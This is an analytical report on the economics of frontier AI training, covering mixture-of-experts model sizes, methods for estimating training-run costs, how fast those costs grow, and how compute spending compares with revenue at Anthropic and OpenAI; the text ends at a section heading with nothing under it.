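The square-root rule assumes that a model uses every parameter on every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a minority of them. At nearly every layer of Kimi K3, a small routing calculation sends each token to 16 of 896 groups of parameters, called experts. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* reports that 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, are active for each token. The model has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does about 40% less arithmetic on each token.

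The idle parameters are useful because different tokens use different experts. Kimi K2's developers found that adding experts kept improving the model even when the number of active parameters stayed fixed, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The same review explains that this has a limit, because choosing among more experts, moving their parameters out of memory and sending tokens between chips all take time. Eventually each expert receives too few tokens at once to keep a chip busy, and doing less arithmetic no longer makes training faster.

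It is unclear how to apply Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter to a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K2 trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, 24 times what the ratio recommends, but only 15.5 per total parameter, slightly fewer than it recommends. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) treats total and active parameters as separate variables and fits a new scaling law to 150 training runs. The largest of those runs used 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so applying the law to frontier models requires a very large extrapolation.

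### Smaller models trained for longer

Chinchilla's ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, and it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. With two operations per parameter for each token served,

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × served tokens

Suppose a developer expects a 70-billion-parameter model to process 10 trillion tokens for customers. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and serving it takes 1.4 × 10²⁴. A model half the size would halve the serving compute. The developer could then train the smaller model on up to 6.1 trillion tokens, about 175 per parameter, before its lifetime compute exceeded the larger model's. If the smaller model becomes as good before that point, it uses less compute overall.

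In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to conclude that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. In 47 test models, quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although scaling laws fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens would help.

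Developers now do this deliberately, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta released 70-billion-parameter versions of both Llama 2 and Llama 3, but trained the later one on more than seven times as many tokens. Training on more data, along with other advances, has made small models much better. Scientific American reports that Chinchilla passed 60% on MMLU in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, and that by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do the same.

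### How served models shrank, and whether they have grown back

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) argued that the leading closed models had shrunk nearly tenfold after GPT-4. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, inferred their sizes from their speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo, which followed it, cost $30 and ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second, while GPT-4o cost $10 and ran at 100 to 150. Using a model of serving costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4.

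Erdil says this estimate of GPT-4o's size could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the error may be larger. The calculation starts from the rumoured size of GPT-4 and treats GPT-4o as a scaled-down copy. If GPT-4o activates a smaller share of its parameters than GPT-4 does, it could have many more parameters than estimated and run just as fast. The evidence that GPT-4o uses less compute per token is much stronger than the evidence that it is small.

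Erdil attributes the shrinking mainly to the surge in customers after ChatGPT and to the switch to Chinchilla's rule. Developers had also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees needs to write quickly. Since the switch to Chinchilla's rule could happen only once, Erdil expected sizes to recover, and gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

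Newer hardware has removed one obstacle to that. A model is cheapest to serve when its parameters fit in the memory of a group of chips joined by very fast links. Kimi K3 stores its parameters mostly as four-bit numbers, half a byte each, so they take up about 1,400 gigabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100s holds 640 gigabytes, so the parameters don't fit on even two of them. They do fit on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which holds about 2,300 gigabytes. Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems link 72 chips and hold well over 13,000 gigabytes.

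Total parameter counts have risen again, at least among open-weight models, whose sizes outsiders can check. The largest of the leading open-weight models had 405 billion parameters in mid-2024 and 2.8 trillion in mid-2026. Active parameter counts have not recovered in the same way. Kimi K3 uses about a quarter as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B. Closed developers have published too little to test Erdil's forecast, though Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters.

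Total model size has grown slowly since 2021. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) cites a finding by the research firm Omdia that the parameter counts of frontier models have risen only about 5% a year since then, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. The rate depends on the models chosen. Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model, already had 1.2 trillion parameters in 2021, and growth from GLaM to Kimi K3 was about 20% a year. Both rates are far below the 2.2-fold annual growth that the square-root rule predicts.

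### Which measure of size still means something

Total parameters still determine how much memory a model needs, and therefore which machines can run it. Active parameters and the number of training tokens together give a better estimate of training compute.

Neither total nor active parameter count reliably predicts ability. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. In its developers' tests, the model came first or second among open-weight models on most programming and agentic tasks (which require a series of actions), although all but one of the comparison models had more active parameters. It lagged on expert-level science and factual recall. Extra parameters may matter more for storing facts than for carrying out tasks, but results from one model can't establish that.

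Even together, active parameters and pre-training tokens no longer account for all of a model's training compute. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, on its Kimi blog as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute. With no new pre-training run, it scored 61% on the company's own test of long programming tasks, up from 56% for Kimi K3. A developer's spending can therefore keep rising while its models stay the same size, so the burden of staying at the frontier has to be measured in compute and money.

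## What a training run costs and how fast the cost has risen

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $2 million and training Grok 4 in 2025 cost about $500 million. Developers seldom publish these costs, so researchers estimate them from the chips used, the hours they ran and the prices at the time. Cottier and colleagues produced the most detailed estimates, measuring cost in three ways: the value the hardware loses during the run, the cost of renting the same hardware, and the cost of developing the whole model, including staff.

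### Charging a run for the hardware it uses up

To find a run's amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues estimate how much value the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, so the loss depends on how fast computing power per dollar improves. Cottier and colleagues put that improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves hardware with 72% of its value after one year.

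They first find the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. If a developer has not disclosed the hours, they divide the training compute by the speed the chips probably reached. The hardware cost then takes three steps:

price per installed chip = chip price × server factor × network factor

value at the start of training = price per installed chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since purchase)

hardware cost = value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

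The server factor covers the processors, memory and internal links around each chip, plus the seller's markup. It ranged from 1.54 to 1.69 for the three Nvidia chips with known prices. The network factor is 1.23, because the equipment that joins servers into a cluster makes up about 19% of the total. In the last line, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.322 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10). This calculation treats the loss as linear, which is accurate for short runs but slightly too high for long ones, giving 32% instead of 28% over a full year.

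Electricity comes on top:

electricity cost = chip-hours × rated power × average load × building overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

Graphics chips draw about 75% of their rated power on average during training, and cooling and power distribution add about 10% at the largest companies' data centres.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a year after buying them at the 2020 price of $15,000 each.

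- With its share of servers and network, each chip costs $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 = $30,600, so the cluster costs $306 million.
- When training starts a year later, each chip is worth $30,600 ÷ 1.38 = $22,200.
- The run takes 10,000 × 100 × 24 = 24 million chip-hours, or 2,740 chip-years. The hardware cost is $22,200 × 2,740 × 0.322 = $19.6 million.
- If each chip and its share of the server are rated at 0.8 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs 24 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 = $1.3 million.

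The run costs about $21 million, or 7% of the price of the cluster.

### The cost of renting, and of developing the whole model

The cost of renting is simpler to calculate, because a cloud provider's hourly price already includes servers, network and power. At $2 per chip-hour, the same 24 million chip-hours would cost $48 million. Cottier and colleagues used the listed price for a three-year commitment, since providers negotiate and large customers rarely pay the full hourly rate. Their rental estimates were still about twice the amortised ones on average. They prefer the amortised figures for frontier models, whose developers mostly own their hardware or rent it under private agreements.

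The amortised figures may be too low, however. They leave out the data centre's buildings and maintenance, and servers make up only 60% of the full cost of owning a very large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Cottier and colleagues could check their method against two models whose developers had disclosed both hardware and cost:

| Model | Cost of the final run, from disclosures | Amortised estimate | Rental estimate |
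|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (research collaboration, 2022) | about $1.2 million | $0.8–0.9 million | $2.0 million |
| OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) | $2.0 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |

The amortised estimate was too low in both comparisons. The BLOOM comparison is approximate because the disclosed budget covered the whole project, and Cottier and colleagues assigned part of it to the final run in proportion to the energy that run used.

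The third measure adds the cost of experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues accounted for the first two by multiplying the compute of the final run by a factor with a median of 2.2. They estimated staff pay from the list of contributors on each model's paper. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model and cost $330,000 a year, including shares in the company. In the example, the cost of hardware and electricity rises to $46 million, and staff would add $30 million if 300 people contributed over 18 months.

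| Measure | Example run |
|---|---|
| Buying the cluster | $306 million |
| Developing the model, with staff | $76 million |
| Renting the chips for the final run | $48 million |
| Amortised hardware and electricity for the final run | $21 million |

A news story could accurately give any of these as the cost of the model, and the highest is almost 15 times the lowest.

### What 41 frontier models cost

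Cottier and colleagues applied the amortised method to 41 models released between October 2015 and December 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that the cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The other ways of measuring cost gave similar growth rates.

| Measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
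| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

These figures come from the revised paper. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the first version, reports the same 2.4-fold growth across 45 models, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

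The growth rate hardly changed when Cottier and colleagues assumed faster or slower depreciation, used different starting dates, or included the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10. An error that overstated the cost of every run by 30% would not affect the growth rate.

The cost of an individual model is much less certain. Cottier and colleagues put the likely error at a factor of three or four for models trained on chips with a market price, and a factor of five for those trained on Google's TPU chips, which have no purchase price because Google has never sold them. They estimated the price of a TPU v4 at about $2,200 from its manufacturing cost and about $12,100 from the price of graphics chips with the same performance, then took the geometric mean, roughly $5,200.

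This helps explain why Gemini Ultra appears cheaper than GPT-4 in Epoch AI's list of costs, although it used more than twice as much compute.

| Model | Developer | Release | Final run, 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (translation) | Google | September 2016 | $200,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | DeepMind | October 2017 | $600,000 |
| OpenAI Five (video game) | OpenAI | December 2019 | $4 million |
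| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | $2 million |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | $3 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | $30 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | $500 million |

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a final training run, other server parts 29%, the network between servers 17%, and electricity 9%.

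Staff account for a large share of the cost when all of a model's development is counted. Cottier and colleagues estimated the development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49%, computing hardware for 47–64% and electricity for 2–6%. If staff pay is counted without company shares, the staff portion falls to 19–33%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff portion, perhaps because many people worked on it (its paper lists 941 contributors) and the hardware was cheap for Google.

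The staff share barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. OpenAI listed 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but in these two, staff costs did not become negligible as computing costs grew. If hardware was 47–64% of GPT-4's development cost, the whole project cost roughly $140–190 million, about four times the $40 million cost of its final training run.

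### Why growth estimates range from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold

Ben Cottier had tried a simpler method a year earlier, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). It needs only a model's training compute and release date:

hardware cost = training compute ÷ (computing power per dollar × utilisation × working life of the chip)

Cottier estimated computing power per dollar from a trend line for graphics chips. For every model, he assumed that the chips ran at 35% utilisation and lasted two years. He left out the cost of electricity, servers and networks. He then combined this method with one based on the actual chips used, and found that training costs across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 grew 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude), with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 3.6.

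The cost of the 25 large-scale systems in Cottier's data had grown more slowly, by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since late 2015, or 1.6-fold. The early AlphaGo systems flatten this trend, as they do the trend in compute. Cottier pointed out that the gap between the two growth rates could not last, because ordinary systems would soon have overtaken the largest ones. The slower trend implied that a large-scale system would cost about $80 million at the start of 2030, but by Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4 cost six times that in 2025.

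Epoch AI now publishes two growth rates for the cost of training. Its training costs page gives 2.4-fold a year, the same rate as in the paper by Cottier and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Its November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, the cost would rise 80-fold at the first rate and 525-fold at the second.

The dashboard doesn't state which models or years its figure of 3.5-fold annual growth in cost covers, but it presents the figure alongside the fivefold annual growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020. The two rates are consistent, because together they imply that each dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute every year, close to the recent improvement in chips. The most likely reason the 3.5-fold rate is higher than the 2.4-fold rate is therefore that it describes language models since 2020, whereas the 2.4-fold rate covers models of every kind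 since 2016.

Epoch AI's cost estimates support this. The cost of the record run rose 2.4-fold a year from GNMT in 2016 to Grok 4 in 2025, and 2.9-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Game-playing systems were already expensive in the 2010s, and OpenAI Five cost twice as much as GPT-3, so a trend that includes them starts higher and rises more slowly. Including runs on Google's chips also lowers the 2.4-fold rate, since Cottier and colleagues found threefold growth without them.

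Comparing two models is a crude way to measure a trend, and the starting year explains only part of the gap between 2.4 and 3.5. But for a company trying to stay among the leading developers of language models, a rate of about three or a little more describes the recent past better than 2.4.

### The billion-dollar training run

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million and multiplied by 2.4 a year. Estimates for three later runs allow a rough check of that forecast.

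The first is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it worked from the hardware:

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

At the geometric midpoint of each range, a training run uses 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour and costs about $390 million. The cost is $130 million if all three values are at the low end of their ranges and $1.2 billion if all three are at the high end, though all three are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

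Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, and calculated the cost in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour came to $490 million. Depreciation plus electricity also came to $490 million, whereas for earlier models the rental estimate had usually been about double the other. The agreement makes the price per hour more credible, but it can't confirm the number of hours, because both calculations use the same number. Epoch AI inferred that number from xAI's often vague public statements about how much it had scaled up training since Grok 3.

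If the cost of the most expensive training run had grown 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about $305 million in July 2025. Grok 4 cost well over that, so costs were above the forecast by mid-2025.

The rise in costs then seems to have paused. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so a more expensive run could be missing from it.

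GPT-6 Astra came out two months later. Its training compute is estimated at 1.9 times Grok 4's, so at Grok 4's cost per operation, the run would have cost about $920 million. But OpenAI trained it on newer chips. If computing power per dollar improved by 49% a year in the meantime, as Epoch AI finds for AI chips in general, the cost would be about $580 million. Reinforcement learning could raise that figure, because it keeps chips less busy than pre-training does, which makes each operation more expensive. The model spends much of that stage generating answers, and Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for it, against 15–35% for pre-training.

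The central estimates suggest that the first billion-dollar run is close but hasn't happened yet, and Cottier and colleagues' forecast looks about right. But the compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so that run may already have happened.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected much faster growth. Cottier and colleagues cite an April 2024 interview in which he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years. GPT-4.5, the main run of 2024 with a detailed estimate, probably cost about 40% of the $1 billion. The $10 billion is 20 times the estimated cost of Grok 4.

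Both predictions look more accurate if they refer to the full price of the hardware, although Cottier and colleagues read them as amortised costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of $35 billion and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, a cluster to train GPT-4.5 would have cost $2–5 billion to build.

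Cottier's 2023 forecast was more accurate than his trend lines. He set aside the slow trend for large systems and used his own judgement to adjust for a likely slowdown and for biases in the data. He forecast that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Epoch AI's later figure for Grok 4 is about 30% higher. He expected growth to slow to 1.6-fold a year after 2025, with the cost of a single run reaching $233 billion, about 1% of the United States' economic output in 2021, around 2040. At the 3.1-fold annual growth he found for all systems, a run would have reached that cost in 2032.

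### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that training its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million. The figure is the rental price of the final run, based on roughly 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes staff costs and the purchase of the chips.

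Comparing the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run with a rival's total spending greatly exaggerates the difference. OpenAI's $5 billion bill for research and training compute in 2024 was almost 900 times as much, but it covered a whole year and several models. The final run of GPT-4.5, a much larger model, cost about 70 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The final run of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, cost about nine times as much. That estimate is amortised and would probably be higher at rental prices. Part of the gap with Llama is a real saving, because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses far fewer parameters on each token.

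The experiments that DeepSeek left out probably cost more than the final run. If the final run took the same share of research compute spending as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (9.6–22.6%), developing DeepSeek-V3 took about $25–58 million of compute. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek's own share is unknown and the other companies' shares cover everything each developed over about a year.

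A company behind the frontier might still need fewer experiments than a leader, because it can read published methods, study a rival's model, train on that model's output, or learn from the model's existence that an approach works. Denain and Wu reason that such companies should then devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction. It has the highest share of the three companies, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, no higher than Z.ai's, although that calculation leaves out only the video models' final runs and not the research behind them.

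The cost of a final run is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of repeating a known training recipe, but a poor guide to the cost of developing it. A company that wants to lead in every field has to pay for both the development and the final run, while one that is content to follow may be able to leave much of the development cost to its rivals.

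## Whether costs rise faster than scale, capability and revenue

Training costs have risen more slowly than training compute but faster than model size. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the two AI companies with the highest sales, revenue has so far kept pace with spending on compute. Comparing growth rates like these means dividing their logarithms:

cost elasticity = ln(growth in cost) ÷ ln(growth in scale)

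The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which cost rises when scale rises by 1%. Cost grows in proportion to scale if the elasticity is 1, more slowly if it is below 1, and faster if it is above 1.

### Cost against compute

Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year and training costs growing 3.5-fold. The elasticity of cost with respect to compute is ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 = 0.78, so a tenfold increase in compute has come with a sixfold increase in cost.

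Large runs don't get a discount for their size. A developer that doubles its order for today's chips pays roughly twice as much, so at any one moment the elasticity is close to 1. It falls below 1 over time because each dollar buys more compute than it did the year before:

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

The dashboard's two trends imply that compute per dollar grew 1.43-fold a year. That is close to Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted figure of 1.49-fold a year for chips since 2023, though the chip figure covers different years and excludes all other equipment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a slower historical gain of about 30% a year. The elasticity changes little whichever of these rates is used.

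| Growth in compute per dollar | Where the figure comes from | Growth in cost if compute grows 5× | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00× | no improvement | 5.0× | 1.00 |
| 1.30× | historical rate | 3.8× | 0.84 |
| 1.43× | implied by cost and compute trends | 3.5× | 0.78 |
| 1.49× | AI chips since 2023 | 3.4× | 0.75 |

The first row matches the period from 2023 to mid-2024, when performance per dollar was nearly flat. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. A developer that expanded in early 2024 therefore got much less compute per dollar than one that waited a year.

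Older data also suggest that cost grows more slowly than compute. Cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year in Cottier's 2023 study, while compute for broadly the same systems grew by about 0.7, which gives an elasticity of 0.70. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of Cottier's two methods derived cost from compute and the chip trend, which guarantees an elasticity below 1 as long as chips improve. The other method covered only 48 systems and found cost growth of 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, which implies an even lower elasticity, but Cottier attributed the difference to the smaller sample.

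In the later paper, Cottier and colleagues found that costs tripled each year for models trained on chips other than Google's. The compute of the ten largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which implies that cost rises as compute to the power of 0.77. Their headline cost growth of 2.4-fold a year gives an exponent of 0.61, but that would require compute per dollar to grow 1.75-fold a year, much faster than chips improved. Google's cheaper chips probably explain much of the difference.

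Training costs can rise steeply even when the elasticity is below 1. Over five years at the dashboard's rates, the cost of each operation falls to about a sixth, but the cost of the largest run rises 525-fold. If runs stopped getting longer and compute grew only 3.2-fold a year, the cost of the largest run would grow 2.1-fold a year at the current rate of chip improvement.

### Cost against model size

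Under the square-root rule, fivefold growth in compute means 2.24-fold growth in parameters. The elasticity of cost with respect to model size is then ln 3.5 ÷ ln 2.24 = 1.56, twice the elasticity with respect to compute. A compute-optimal model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute, but at the recent pace of chip improvement it would cost about 36 times as much by the time developers reached that scale.

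Frontier models have grown much less than the rule predicts. Omdia's figure of 5% annual growth in parameter counts would put the elasticity at about 26, and the 20% annual growth between GLaM and Kimi K3 would put it at about 7. These elasticities are so high mostly because developers chose to put compute into more data and post-training instead of more parameters.

These calculations also combine growth rates from different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020, Omdia's in 2021 and the chip trend in 2023, and the dashboard gives no starting year for its cost trend. Cost has grown more slowly than compute under every plausible combination of these rates, but the elasticity varies, so 0.6 to 0.85 is a fairer summary than 0.78.

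### Each step in capability costs more than the last

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers combine test results into an index. The best score on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. An elasticity would be meaningless because the index has no true zero, but the cost of each additional point is easy to calculate.

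The score rises linearly while cost grows exponentially. If the score gains 14 points a year and costs grow 3.5-fold a year, each point costs about 9% more than the one before. At that rate, doubling the cost corresponds to a gain of about 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the slower pace of models without reasoning, the same doubling corresponds to only about 3 points.

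Spending alone would have achieved less than this, because training methods also improved over the same period. Equal gains on the index also differ in value to customers. A few points that let a model finish a day's work unaided could be worth far more than the same number of points gained earlier.

### Matching an earlier model gets cheaper

The cost of matching a given model falls over time, even as the best models become more expensive to train. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. Each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, so the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability would fall about 4.5-fold a year. A model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $110 million to match after one year and $25 million after two.

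The threefold rate is uncertain, and it averages over sudden gains such as the one from reasoning models. A follower gets the full saving only if it knows the better methods, which leading developers increasingly keep secret.

Open-weight models give a rough test of how quickly other developers catch up, because most come from companies that are not at the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match the scores of the best closed models. Epoch AI measures the gap with its capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, including 8 private ones whose questions developers cannot see.

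| Measurement | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American one (Amazon's Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | undated | 4–6 months |
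| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | undated | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models' lag is about twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and some of the questions may end up in its training data, so the public-test figures probably understate the lag. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.5-fold a year, a developer three months behind the leader spends about 30% less to reach the same capability, and one nine months behind spends about two-thirds less.

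It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. Mozilla finds that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in under a year. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between its two measurements.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much the follower spent. Amazon can spend far more than Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, but is further behind, so catching up evidently takes more than money.

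In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on an index of test scores and cost 30% as much to use. It was three points behind the top closed model and cost 60% as much. A leading developer therefore has only a few months to charge for an ability that nobody else offers.

### Compute spending and revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Revenue has to pay for a company's whole compute bill, and the final training run is only part of it. Anthropic's bill is the best documented because the company published its accounts in October 2026, before a planned share sale. The table combines You's figure for compute in 2023 with figures from those filings, as reported in Parekh's *AI* (2026), Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The compute figures for the two quarters of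 2025 are calculated from the published ratios.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, full year | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| January–March 2025 | $376 million | about $940 million | $2.51 |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $1.45 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
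| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

From 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised compute bill grew about 90-fold and its revenue about 1,650-fold, an elasticity of compute cost to revenue of 0.61. Starting from 2023 exaggerates the improvement, because Anthropic had barely begun to sell anything then. But the ratio of compute cost to revenue also fell by four-fifths between early 2025 and mid-2026, when the company already had substantial sales.

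In the latest quarter, by contrast, compute spending grew faster than revenue. It rose 77% while revenue rose 47%, an elasticity of about 1.5. One quarter is too little to establish a new trend, and unusually expensive short-term capacity accounts for much of the increase in spending.

OpenAI's figures are less complete. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Greg Brockman's testimony that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

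*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $13 billion in August 2025 and more than $40 billion a year later. Spending and revenue both roughly tripled, so the elasticity is about 1. The compute bill was about 1.2 times the August run rate in both years. OpenAI's revenue has kept pace with its costs, whereas Anthropic's has risen a great deal relative to its costs.

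Part of that contrast comes from accounting. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its share of the price as revenue, while Anthropic records the full price. This makes Anthropic's compute costs a smaller fraction of its reported revenue than they would be under OpenAI's method.

Compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You). The two companies' combined revenue run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue was therefore growing faster than compute spending until at least August. Revenue growth may already be slowing within 2026, since the run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again (You and Bye).

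Apart from these two, every company that mainly develops models had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Google and Meta can pay for models with income from their other businesses, but smaller independent developers have no other business to draw on.

### Training and serving as shares of revenue

Companies rarely publish the split between research and serving customers. Epoch AI has figures for three companies, though those for Anthropic rely on press reports of projections near the end of the year.

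| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research and training compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |
| Inference compute per dollar of revenue | $0.60 | $0.72 | $0.33 |

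All three companies earned more from customers than they spent on compute to serve them. Research spending was the problem, especially at the two smaller companies. Since it doesn't depend on the number of customers, it takes up a smaller share of revenue as sales grow.

Anthropic's later accounts show that inference became cheaper as well. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's entire compute bill came to 48 cents per dollar of revenue, less than the 60 cents that inference alone had cost earlier. This is consistent with efficiency gains across the industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power handled about 1.8 times as much agent work.

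Some services still cost too much to run. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, Elon Musk said in November 2026 that Grok Bot, an always-on AI agent, had been unsustainably expensive to serve relative to its revenue.

The final training run has become a small expense relative to the leading developers' revenue. GPT-4's cost about $40 million, more than OpenAI's revenue of $28 million in 2022, the year before the model's release. The central estimates for GPT-6 Astra, $580 million to $920 million, are about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026. Even if the true cost were several times higher, OpenAI could pay for the run from a few months' sales, and the strain on its budget comes from its other compute spending.

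### What could make compute more expensive

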